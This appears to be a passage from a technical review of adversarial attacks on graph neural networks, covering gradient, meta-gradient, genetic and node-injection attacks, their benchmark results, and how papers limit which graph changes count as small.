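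For several years, researchers mostly ignored genetic search in favor of gradients. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that the 2018 version was weak because of how it scored and mutated its candidates. Their attack, EvA, improves both parts for attacks on many nodes at once. With a budget of 5% of the edges attached to the attacked nodes, a version close to the 2018 algorithm reduced a GCN's accuracy on a version of Cora to 78.9%. The leading gradient attack, PRBCD, reduced it to 66.5%, and EvA reduced it to 53.0%.

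Most of the improvement came from scoring each candidate by the classifier's accuracy instead of its cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so the old version wasted edges on nodes that were already misclassified.

In attacks on single nodes, PRBCD did better when it could flip one edge, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips per node, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. This agrees with the results for deleting one citation, where the gradient came close to the optimum, and suggests that gradient-based attacks fall furthest short of the optimum when success depends on the combined effect of several flips.

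### Why the two sets of numbers can't be compared

Nettack reduced the share of correctly classified targets on Cora from 90% to 1%, while RL-S2V reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%. It would be a mistake to conclude that Nettack is the stronger method, because the experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Nettack experiment | RL-S2V experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Adding or deleting links and changing words, up to the target's number of links plus two | Deleting one link |
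| Target model | Retrained on the altered graph | Left unchanged |
| Nodes tested | 40 per split, all of which the surrogate had classified correctly | 1,000, of which the GCN already misclassified 19% |
| Version of Cora | 2,810 articles and 7,981 links | 2,708 articles and 5,429 links |
| Labels used for training | About 280 | 140 |

The budget probably matters most. Nettack could make six changes to an article with four links, including adding links to articles on other subjects, while RL-S2V could only remove one link. Exhaustive search had already shown that no method could reduce the accuracy of that GCN below 70.7% by deleting one link per target, so under the same rule Nettack could have beaten RL-S2V by at most half a percentage point.

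## Gradient attacks rewritten for edges

Most of the graph attacks that followed GradArgmax and Nettack use a gradient to rank edge flips. They use the same estimate of how much a flip helps the attack and differ mainly in how they handle errors in that estimate.

### What one flip is worth

Each entry A_uv of the adjacency matrix is 0 or 1. Flipping the edge between nodes u and v changes the entry by 1 − 2A_uv, which is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. Multiplying this change by the derivative of the loss predicts the effect of the flip:

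estimated gain = (1 − 2A_uv) · ∂L/∂A_uv

In the GradArgmax example, the missing edge has a gain of 0.8, and the two existing edges have gains of 0.5 and −1.2. In an undirected graph, each edge fills two entries of the adjacency matrix, A_uv and A_vu, so the attacker adds the gains of both.

The gradient estimate of how flipping an edge changes the loss is HotFlip's estimate for an alphabet of two symbols, "absent" and "present". An absent edge is the one-hot vector (1, 0), and a present edge is (0, 1). HotFlip subtracts the derivative for the old symbol from the derivative for the new one. The derivative for "absent" is 0 because an absent edge carries no message, and the derivative for "present" is ∂L/∂A_uv.

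| Flip | Change to the one-hot vector | HotFlip's estimate | (1 − 2A_uv) · ∂L/∂A_uv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing edge | (−1, +1) | ∂L/∂A_uv − 0 | +∂L/∂A_uv |
| Delete an existing edge | (+1, −1) | 0 − ∂L/∂A_uv | −∂L/∂A_uv |

The search is different, however, because a graph can have millions of positions with one possible replacement each, while a short text has few positions with dozens of possible replacements each. An attacker who may only add edges picks the one with the largest positive derivative, which is how the attack on Android malware chose its features.

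### The fast gradient attack

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, built an attack called FGA on this estimate. The attacker trains a GCN and averages the two derivatives for each pair of nodes. The rule for choosing flips is then the same as in GradArgmax, which had appeared a few months earlier. Chen, Wu and colleagues name Nettack as their inspiration and don't cite GradArgmax. In their tests, FGA could add or delete up to 20 edges, and they then retrained the GCN on the altered graph. The GradArgmax experiments on citation networks allowed only one deletion.

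Despite its name, FGA works more like JSMA than FGSM, because it computes a new gradient for every flip and changes one entry completely, whereas FGSM computes one gradient and changes every pixel slightly. Like FGSM, FGA uses the gradient of the loss and chooses the direction of each change from the gradient's sign.

Chen, Wu and colleagues attacked 20 random nodes from each class. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN misclassified, with the average number of changed edges in brackets. A failed attack counts as 20 changes.

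| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, any edge | 100% (2.5) | 100% (3.5) | 88% (8.4) |
| FGA, only the target's edges | 100% (3.2) | 100% (3.9) | 86% (8.8) |
| FGA, only other edges | 88% (6.8) | 91% (7.7) | 26% (17.6) |
| Nettack | 93% (6.1) | 88% (6.9) | 83% (11.9) |
| DICE | 55% (9.1) | 70% (9.9) | 50% (11.9) |
| Random changes | 6% (17.0) | 2% (19.4) | 0% (20.0) |

DICE is a simple method that uses class labels but no gradients. It deletes random links within a class and adds random links between classes.

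FGA outperformed Nettack, whereas the gradient attack that Zügner and colleagues tested had done worse than Nettack on all three datasets. Part of the reason may be that FGA accepts any edge flip, while Nettack rejects flips that would noticeably change how links are distributed across the graph. That check also makes Nettack much slower. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack was slightly ahead of FGA on citation networks.

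The edges FGA chose on the GCN also misled five other methods, including DeepWalk. On Cora, changing only the target's edges succeeded at least 96% of the time against each of them, but took an average of 5.6 to 6.4 changes, compared with 3.2 on the GCN. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) compares how Nettack's changes transfer between models to how adversarial images do.

### Averaging the gradient between absent and present

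*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the ReLU function to illustrate how a derivative can misjudge the effect of changing a whole edge. ReLU rises by 1 when its input goes from 0 to 1, but the paper takes its derivative at 0 to be 0. An attacker who relied on that derivative would conclude that the change has no effect.

Their solution is integrated gradients, a method that researchers had developed to explain the decisions of image classifiers. If a is the strength of a single edge, averaging the derivative over the whole way from absent to present gives the exact effect of adding it:

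L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ L′(a) da

In the simplified network from the previous section, the derivative at the start gave an estimated change of −0.61, but the true change was −0.46. Averaging the derivatives at 20 evenly spaced strengths, from 0.05 to 1, gives −0.45.

Doing this separately for every pair of nodes would take more work than testing every flip. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore change all the entries of the adjacency matrix together. To score deletions, they scale the matrix up from all zeros to the real graph. To score additions, they use a path between the real graph and one in which every pair of nodes has an edge. About 20 gradients are then enough to score every pair, but the scores are no longer exact for single flips, because each derivative comes from a graph in which all the other edges have also changed.

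IG-FGSM and IG-JSMA both score possible changes to the graph by averaging gradients. IG-FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, and IG-JSMA uses the gradient of a class's output. The untargeted version of IG-JSMA looks for changes that lower the output of the predicted class. It keeps JSMA's focus on class outputs but drops the two conditions of the saliency map and the search for pairs. It can change features as well as edges. It scores all the changes once at the start and makes them in order of score, whereas FGA recomputes the gradient after every flip.

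In a test on 100 random nodes per dataset, JSMA with ordinary gradients left the GCN correct on 4 nodes in Cora, 6 in Citeseer and 4 in Polblogs. IG-JSMA left it correct on 0, 1 and 1. The improvement is consistent but small, because the ordinary version already succeeded on at least 94% of the nodes. That success rate is hard to reconcile with the view that gradients fail on discrete data.

A second test measured the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong one. On 40 targets in Cora, the average margin was −0.90 after IG-JSMA and about −0.83 after FGSM, JSMA or Nettack. Each attack made the GCN misclassify at least 39 of the targets, but its wrong predictions were more confident after IG-JSMA.

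Wu, Wang and colleagues also compared the gradient estimates with the true effects of removing edges around one target node. Integrated gradients with 20 steps agreed well with the true effects, while ordinary gradients gave some importance to almost every edge. They showed this for only one node, which isn't enough to tell how often ordinary gradients go wrong.

### Momentum on edges

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *MGA*, added momentum to FGA, which several of them had helped to develop. They cite Dong and colleagues and make the same argument about poor local maxima and overfitting. Their momentum gradient attack (MGA) updates a memory M at each step:

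Mₖ = μ · Mₖ₋₁ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁

Here gₖ is the table of derivatives for all pairs of nodes at step k, and the decay factor μ is 0.5. The formula is the first line of MI-FGSM. The second line had to change because it moves every pixel by a small amount in each step. MGA instead flips only the edge with the largest absolute value in memory, adding it if the value is positive and deleting it if negative.

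Suppose two missing edges, B and C, have normalised derivatives of 0.30 and 0.10 at the first step, when the attack flips a third edge. After that flip, their derivatives are 0.30 and 0.35. FGA would now add C. MGA gives B a value of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.45 and C a value of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.40, so it adds B, whose derivative was high both times. (The published formula doesn't normalise the first gradient, so in practice the weight of that gradient also depends on its size.)

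The largest improvement was on Polblogs. When the attacker could change any edge, MGA fooled the GCN on every target with an average of 3.2 changes, compared with 88% and 8.4 for FGA. On Cora and Citeseer, FGA already succeeded almost every time, so the number of changes is more informative. These are the averages when the attacker could change only the target's edges:

| Model tested | Cora, FGA | Cora, MGA | Citeseer, FGA | Citeseer, MGA |
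|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (the source) | 3.21 | 1.85 | 3.88 | 2.40 |
| DeepWalk | 6.27 | 3.03 | 6.06 | 5.17 |
| node2vec | 5.58 | 3.10 | 6.50 | 4.97 |
| GraphGAN | 6.40 | 3.22 | 6.67 | 5.55 |

Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that momentum improves transfer, but the table supports this only for Cora. On Cora, momentum reduced the number of changes by 42% on the GCN and by 44% to 52% on the other models. On Citeseer, the reduction was 38% on the GCN but only 15% to 24% on the other models. Momentum seems to have made the attack more efficient in general, whereas its main benefit on images was better transfer.

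A weakness of the comparison is that the two attacks may have faced different random targets, since the FGA figures match those in the 2018 paper to the second decimal place.

### Differentiating through training

FGA, IG-JSMA and MGA choose their flips on a model with fixed weights, even when the experiment then retrains the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) designed an attack that accounts for the retraining, which later papers call Metattack. It aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph with one shared budget, rather than mislead the model about a chosen node.

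Suppose training consists of T steps of gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∇_θ L_train(θₜ, A)

Every step uses the adjacency matrix A, so the final weights θ_T depend on it. An edge therefore affects the attacker's loss both directly and through the weights:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The attacker gets the second by backpropagating through all the training steps. The total is called a meta-gradient because researchers in meta-learning use such gradients to tune settings like the learning rate. Metattack treats the graph as one of these settings.

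In an invented example, a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0. Each training step moves it halfway towards a number a in the training data. After one step w is 0.5a, after two it is 0.75a and after three it is 0.875a. If an attacker raises a by 0.1 before training, w is 0.0875 higher after three steps. The ordinary gradient is computed with w held fixed, so it doesn't include this effect.

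Metattack computes the meta-gradient on Nettack's linear surrogate and multiplies it by 1 − 2A_uv to score each possible edge flip. It makes the permitted flip with the highest score, then trains a new surrogate on the altered graph. Cora-ML, a version of Cora, has 7,981 edges, so a budget of 5% of them requires about 400 training runs of 100 steps each.

The attacker wants the model to fail on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their labels. One version, Meta-Train, maximises the loss on the labelled nodes instead. Another, Meta-Self, uses the surrogate's predictions for the unlabelled nodes as if they were the true labels. These are the shares of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the altered graph, in per cent:

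| Attack (5% of edges) | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE, knowing all labels | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Gradient with final weights held fixed | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The attack with fixed weights, which leaves out the second term of the meta-gradient, did less damage than DICE's random changes and had no effect on Citeseer. This shows how much the second term matters for poisoning. On Citeseer, Meta-Self made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the links.

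Zügner and Günnemann then tested whether Metattack does its damage during training or at prediction time, using a version of Cora-ML in which the attack had changed 25% of the edges. A GCN trained on the original graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. A GCN trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate, even on the original. The attack therefore works by making the model learn bad weights, and it would do little harm to a model that was already trained.

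About 81% of the flips on Cora-ML added edges, and most of the new edges joined nodes of different classes. But DICE also adds edges between classes and did much less damage, so this pattern alone can't explain the attack's effect. Zügner and Günnemann found only slight statistical differences between the added edges and normal ones, and did not explain what makes the chosen edges so harmful.

Backpropagating through training takes a lot of memory because the attacker has to store every training step. A version that needs less memory adds up the ordinary gradients from all the steps without tracking how the weights depend on the graph. On Cora-ML, it raised the error to between 20.7% and 21.8%, depending on the loss used.

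The idea of poisoning a model this way came from research on unlinked data. Zügner and Günnemann credit Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), who had used it against simple linear classifiers but had little success with deep networks. Roli also co-wrote that paper, so the group behind the PDF attack had a documented influence on graph attacks, but through its work on poisoning rather than its evasion attack.

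### Edges as probabilities

FGA and Metattack commit to one flip at a time and may regret an early choice. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this by allowing partial flips while the search is running. They write the altered graph as:

A′ = A + C ∘ S

Off the diagonal, C is 1 − 2A. S is a table with a 1 for every flipped edge and a 0 for every other pair, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The attack lets the entries of S take any value from 0 to 1. If S_uv is 0.3, a missing edge gets a strength of 0.3 and an existing edge drops to 0.7. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to S_uv is the estimated gain of the flip, computed on the partly altered graph. The attack is a version of PGD:

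1. Compute the gradient with respect to S and take a step that increases the model's error.
2. Move S back to the nearest point where every entry lies between 0 and 1 and the entries add up to no more than the budget.
3. Repeat, 200 times in the experiments.
4. Treat the entries as probabilities, draw 20 random sets of flips, and keep the most damaging one within the budget.

The second step subtracts a number μ from every entry and clips the results to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the budget is one flip, and three entries have reached 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Clipping alone gives 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. If the attacker first subtracts 0.35, the result is 0.85, 0.15 and 0, which add up to 1. In each random draw, the first edge has an 85% chance of flipping and the second a 15% chance.

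Rounding would undo a single FGSM step on an edge, but this attack accumulates many small steps before it draws the final graph. It also computes the loss on whole candidate graphs before choosing one, which may reveal an error in the gradient.

Xu, Chen and colleagues changed 5% of the edges and measured the errors of a GCN whose weights stayed fixed, in per cent:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
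| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy version of Meta-Self without retraining | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, Carlini and Wagner's loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

The greedy attack flips one whole edge at a time. Attacks that allow partial flips beat it by about three points on Cora and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on Citeseer. Meta-Self did worse than both kinds of attack because it is designed to target a model that will be retrained.

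To poison a model that will be retrained on the altered graph, Xu, Chen and colleagues alternate between training the weights for 20 steps and taking one step on the edges. On retrained models, their attack did slightly better than Meta-Self on Cora (30.8% error against 29.6%) and slightly worse on Citeseer. They warn that the retrained weights may not have been the best available, which would raise the error for all the attacks. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes Meta-PGD, a later attack that applies PGD to the same problem.

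### Graphs with millions of nodes

PGD has to store a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calculates that the full adjacency matrix takes 1.6 gigabytes for Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, and 24 terabytes for a network of 2.4 million products. An attack needs several times as much memory, about 20 gigabytes for Pubmed.

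Their attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a small random sample of pairs:

1. Draw a block of random node pairs and set each flip probability to 0.
2. Take one PGD step on these pairs and bring the total back within the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with the highest probabilities, up to half the block, and replace the rest with new random pairs.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and continue with PGD on the final block.
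5. Draw flips at random from the probabilities, as in the original PGD attack.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used blocks of a million pairs for 200 rounds on a citation network of 169,000 papers. That network has about 14 billion pairs, so the attack examined at most 1.4% of them. This can work because the attacker only needs enough harmful edges, not the best ones. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD did about as well as PGD on the full matrix, and sometimes better.

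They also found a problem with the loss. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a graph has to divide one budget among all the nodes. The best targets are nodes that the model still classifies correctly, but only just. For two classes, the table shows how strongly three losses push on a node, depending on how far the correct class's logit is ahead of the other:

| Lead of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Carlini and Wagner's loss | tanh loss |
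|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (secure) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| +0.5 (fragile) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.79 |
| −3 (already wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy pushes hardest on nodes that are already wrong, the same flaw that held back the early genetic algorithm. Carlini and Wagner's loss ignores those nodes but treats secure and fragile ones alike. The tanh loss, which Geisler and colleagues proposed, concentrates on nodes near the boundary:

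L = tanh(max_{c ≠ y} z_c − z_y)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and the other term is the highest logit of any wrong class.

For greedy attacks, they recommend cross-entropy summed only over the nodes that are still classified correctly. On Pubmed, this made accuracy fall twice as far as ordinary cross-entropy did. It hardly helped PGD, because the loss no longer included a node once it was misclassified. When PGD then reduced the edge flips to fit the budget, it could weaken the ones that had caused the error until the node was classified correctly again.

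With these losses and a budget of 10% of the edges, the greedy attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.7% to 64.1%, PGD reduced it to 66.2%, and PR-BCD reduced it to 64.5%. The greedy attack now lowered accuracy more than PGD did, so PGD's lead in the 2019 experiment may have come partly from the choice of loss.

Changing about 2% of the edges in the graph of 2.4 million products lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly what a neural network that ignores the edges achieves. A version of the attack for single targets ran on a graph of 111 million nodes using 11 gigabytes of memory.

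Geisler and colleagues also compared PR-BCD with SGA, the attack from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, which saves memory by using a linear surrogate and searching only a small part of the graph around the target. On the network of 169,000 papers, the attacker could change up to a quarter as many edges as the target had. PR-BCD fooled a GCN on 92% of targets, while SGA fooled it on 58%. PR-BCD had the advantage of using the GCN's own weights. When the target model was linear like SGA's surrogate, the success rates were closer, at 91% for PR-BCD and 83% for SGA.

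### The attacks side by side in 2026

Ngo and colleagues tested seven attacks with the same target nodes and training procedure. No attack used the target model's weights. These are the shares of targets that a GCN misclassified after the attacker changed one edge, in per cent:

| Attack | Cora, fixed weights | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, fixed weights | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
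| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 23.5 | 25.2 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 31.9 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 25.6 | 34.3 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 28.1 | 36.4 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 34.3 |

L¹D-RND is a deliberately simple method that picks nodes by their features and number of links, without using a gradient or a surrogate model. GOttack, one of the newer attacks, groups nodes by their position in the graph and concentrates on the most influential groups.

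PR-BCD did best when the model's weights were fixed, and Nettack did best after retraining. Most differences between attacks were small compared with the variation between runs, which was about three to eight points. On Cora, FGA was within about four points of the best attack in both settings, so later refinements added little when the attacker could change only one edge.

Larger budgets leave more room for improvement. For attacks on many nodes at once, the strongest method from 2025 is EvA, a genetic search that uses no gradients and did far more damage than PR-BCD.

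### Who cited whom

The edge-flip estimate is the same as HotFlip's earlier one, but there is no sign that graph researchers took it from HotFlip. Zügner and colleagues don't cite it, nor do Dai and colleagues or the papers on FGA, integrated gradients, Metattack, PGD and MGA. The formula follows from a first-order approximation, so several groups could easily have found it independently.

Jun Zhu co-wrote both the momentum paper by Dong and colleagues and the graph attack paper by Dai and colleagues, but the second doesn't cite the first or use momentum. The Nettack paper doesn't cite Dong and colleagues either. The documented link between momentum and graph attacks is MGA, which a different group introduced in 2020.

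Daniel Lowd, who co-wrote the text-attack paper HotFlip, had earlier worked on linked data. In 2013 he and Torkamani published *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, which Zügner and Günnemann cite. It aims to make models that classify linked items together robust to an adversary who alters the items' features. It appeared five years before Nettack, but it deals with a different kind of model and does not attack edges.

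| Origin | Graph version | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on PDF files | GradArgmax and FGA, which choose the single change that best fits the gradient | Resemblance only. Chen, Wu and colleagues cite Biggio, Fumera and Roli, but that paper has no gradient attack |
| FGSM | FGA and IG-FGSM | Both papers cite FGSM, and IG-FGSM takes its name from it |
| JSMA | IG-JSMA | Wu, Wang and colleagues cite JSMA and reproduce its saliency map |
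| MI-FGSM | MGA | Chen, Chen and colleagues cite it and use its update rule |
| HotFlip | The edge-flip estimate | Same formula, but none of the seven graph papers cites HotFlip |
| Poisoning by differentiating through training | Metattack | Zügner and Günnemann cite Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues and explain what they changed |
| PGD and Carlini and Wagner's loss, both for images | PGD on edges, then PR-BCD | Xu, Chen and colleagues cite both image papers, and Geisler and colleagues build on their attack |

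## Which changes to a graph are small and possible

Nobody can judge a change to a large graph by eye, so researchers had to write rules about which changes an attacker may make. The rules are meant to keep changes hard to notice, within the attacker's power and too small to alter the correct answer, but a rule that achieves one of these aims often fails at another.

### Counting edges

Most papers limit only the number of edge flips, either for each target or for the whole graph. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a low limit allows drastic changes, because most nodes in real graphs have few links. Nettack, for example, allows as many flips as the target has links, plus two, so an attacker could delete both links of a two-link node and add two new ones.

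A cap on the whole graph can be even looser for a single node. In a version of Cora with 5,278 edges, a budget of 5% allows 263 flips, and the attacker can use all of them on one article.

### Nettack's test on the number of links

Zügner and colleagues thought that a budget might not be enough, so they added two tests. The first concerns the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with d links is proportional to d^(−α). Nettack estimates the exponent α from the n nodes that have at least d_min links:

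α ≈ 1 + n / Σᵢ ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

It then compares two explanations of the original and altered graphs. Either one power law produced both sets of degrees, or each set has its own:

Λ = 2 · (log-likelihood with two separate laws − log-likelihood with one shared law)

If the degrees haven't changed, Λ is 0. Nettack may make a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

This cutoff is far stricter than usual. Two untouched graphs from the same power law would differ by chance, and a statistician would normally call them different only if Λ exceeded 3.84, which happens 5% of the time. That convention limits false alarms (type I errors), but Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering worries more about missing a manipulated graph (a type II error). They couldn't easily calculate how often such misses would happen, but accepting more false alarms generally reduces them, so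 they chose a cutoff that would raise a false alarm for 95% of untouched pairs.

The 95% figure assumes that the two graphs are independent samples. An altered graph shares almost all its links with the original, so the figure doesn't give the probability of catching a real attack. The inspector would also need a copy of the original graph to calculate Λ.

The attack still succeeded under this rule. Without the rule, the degree distribution moved further from the original as the attack made more changes.

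Gosch and colleagues show that a graph can change greatly and still pass the test perfectly. Suppose one edge joins two liberal blogs and another joins two conservative blogs. An attacker replaces them with two edges that each join a liberal blog to a conservative one. Every blog keeps its number of links, so Λ is 0. By repeating this swap, the attacker can turn a graph whose links are mostly within classes into one whose links are mostly between classes.

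*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* proposed another measure, the change in degree assortativity, which is the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links. The paper calculates this change only after the attack, because checking it at every step would take too much computation. Like Nettack's test, the measure fails to detect an attack if the swapped nodes have matching degrees, because assortativity doesn't change.

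### Words that belong together

Nettack's second test applies to features, such as the words in an article. Zügner and colleagues always allow the attacker to remove a word, since it can't create an unusual combination of words. An added word i has to fit the set S of words already in the article:

p(i | S) = (1/|S|) · Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ

The sum runs over the words j in S. Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j appear together in at least one article and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of different words that appear alongside j. The score must be more than half the score of a word that appears with every word in S.

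In an invented example, an article contains "Bayesian", "prior" and "method", which have appeared with 10, 20 and 1,000 other words respectively. The highest possible score is (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.001)/3, or about 0.050, and a new word needs more than half of that, 0.025. "Posterior" has appeared with "Bayesian" and "method" and scores 0.034, so the attacker may add it. "Chemical" has appeared only with "method", which adds little to the score because it appears with so many words, so "chemical" scores 0.0003 and the attacker may not add it.

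Without the test, the words Nettack changed most often in articles on neural networks included "david", which no article in that class had contained. With it, they included "probabilistic", "Bayesian" and "inference". But the test checks only a list of words, and the attacker would still have to write an abstract that contains them.

### Keeping the correct answer the same

Dai and colleagues put the correct answer at the centre of their rules. They accept an altered graph if it meets one of two criteria:

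- **A known true classifier.** If some procedure always gives the correct answer, it must give the same answer before and after the change. This was possible in their experiment on counting the separate pieces of a graph.
- **Few changes close to the target.** If no such procedure exists, the attacker may flip only a small number of edges, and each must join nodes that are at most b links apart.

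"Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data" limits both the number of links an attack can change and the distance between the nodes it can newly link. The paper gives the example of a social network, where it would look suspicious to add or delete many friends in a short time, or to befriend someone with no friends in common. If the distance limit, b, is 2, new links can only go to friends of friends. Nettack has no distance limit and can link the target to any node in the graph.

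Under the second criterion, the correct answer is less likely to change, but it still can. Dai and colleagues found an example in GradArgmax's output. One edge connected the target to a large community of nodes from a single class, and they considered the GCN's new answer reasonable.

### A node with two links

How many new links does it take to change what a node really is? This has an exact answer in a synthetic graph whose rules are known. Gosch and colleagues used a contextual stochastic block model, which generates a graph as follows:

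1. Assign each node to one of two classes at random.
2. Draw its features from a bell curve centred on the average for its class.
3. Link each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

They chose these probabilities so that nodes would have about as many links within and between classes as articles in Cora.

A link to a node of class A is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the new node is also in class A. Suppose a node has two links, both to class A, and its features reveal nothing. The odds that it belongs to class A are then 4.2 × 4.2, or about 18 to 1. Every new link to class B divides the odds by 4.2:

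| New links to class B | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 for A |
| 2 | Even |
| 3 | 4.2 to 1 for B |
| 4 | 18 to 1 for B |

Three new links are enough, and Nettack's budget would allow four. Deleting one of the original links has the same effect on the odds as adding one to class B.

Informative features make the node's predicted class harder to change. If K is the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations, then features exactly typical of class A multiply the odds for A by e^(K²/2). When K is 1, this factor is 1.6, and three links are still enough. When K is 3, the factor is 90, and the attacker needs six links, which is more than the budget allows.

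### How often common budgets go too far

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes and added test nodes one at a time. They linked each test node to nodes of the other class until the budget ran out, then calculated its most likely class from the known probabilities. These are the shares of test nodes whose most likely class changed, in per cent:

| Budget per node | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
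|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 links | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 links | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many as the node has | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| As many as the node has, plus two | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row is Nettack's budget. When K is 1, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time from features alone and 91.7% with links as well, so links matter a lot. When K is 5, it is right 99.3% of the time from features alone.

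The 99.4% figure describes what the budget permits if the attacker uses all of it. A strong attack often fools the network before using the whole budget, so the figure doesn't mean that almost all published attacks changed the correct answer. Gosch and colleagues therefore count a graph as adversarial only if the network changes its answer while the best possible classifier keeps the original one.

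They also describe the opposite error, over-robustness, where the most likely class changes but the network's prediction doesn't. With K at 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's number of links, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a weak attack, which linked the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. The share was 11.4% with Nettack and 7.6% with a greedy gradient attack.

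Weak attacks can therefore make the wrong model look best. Label propagation, which spreads known labels along the links, seemed the least robust model in a test with DICE's random links. After Gosch and colleagues corrected for changes in the most likely class, it was the most robust for K up to 0.5. The correction hardly changed the rankings under strong attacks, so earlier comparisons that used such attacks probably still hold.

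This is harder to apply to real graphs because nobody knows the best possible classifier for them. On Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for a node with one link stayed the same even after the node gained more than ten links to similar-looking nodes of another class. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. For almost 80% of nodes in another version of Cora, a single well-chosen link could change the prediction. Both results can be true because many links to similar nodes can leave a GCN's prediction unchanged, while one link to an unusual node can change it.

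The argument also depends on what "true class" means. A fraudster who befriends honest users is still a fraudster, because the links are only evidence of the class. Enough false evidence would mislead even a perfect classifier, so a successful attack of this kind doesn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. But if the classes are communities defined by their links, new links can change a node's true class.

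Over-robustness can be a security problem too. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest person's social media account and misuses it. A detector that ignores the account's new links will keep classifying it as honest. Combining a GCN with label propagation reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy.

### Adding accounts instead of editing links

Few attackers can edit links between strangers, but opening new accounts is easy. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds nodes, chooses their features and links them to existing nodes without changing the original links. The budget limits how many nodes the attacker can add and how many links each can have.

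Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, criticise earlier injection attacks for creating nodes that stand out. Some gave every new node the same number of links, and others gave nodes fractional features in a graph where all real features are 0 or 1. GANI tries to avoid this. It adds nodes one at a time:

1. Pick an original node at random and give the new node the same number of links, up to twice the average.
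2. Assign the new node a random class and give it the features that are most common in that class. The number of features is the average for the original nodes.
3. List the original nodes of other classes, test a link to each, and keep the more damaging half as candidates.
4. Use a genetic algorithm to find a good combination of neighbours among them.

The genetic algorithm keeps 40 combinations and improves them over 100 rounds. It scores each one by how many nodes a linear surrogate misclassifies. Many combinations score equally, so it breaks ties in favour of the one that most reduces the share of links joining nodes of the same class.

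Fang and colleagues used their attack, GANI, to add 5% more nodes to each graph, then retrained a GCN. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.3% on Cora and from 72.9% to 70.3% on Citeseer. The best of five other attacks reduced it to 81.0% and 70.8%, but most of these attacks were designed for other tasks and had to be adapted. When GANI used the true labels instead of the surrogate's predictions, accuracy on Cora fell to 74.9%.

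The degree distribution looked much the same after the attack, even with 10% more nodes. The new nodes' features are easier to detect, because step 2 gives all new nodes of a class the same features. On Cora, adding 5% means 124 new nodes, or about 18 with identical features for each of the seven subjects. Fang and colleagues mention that an attacker could add some randomness.

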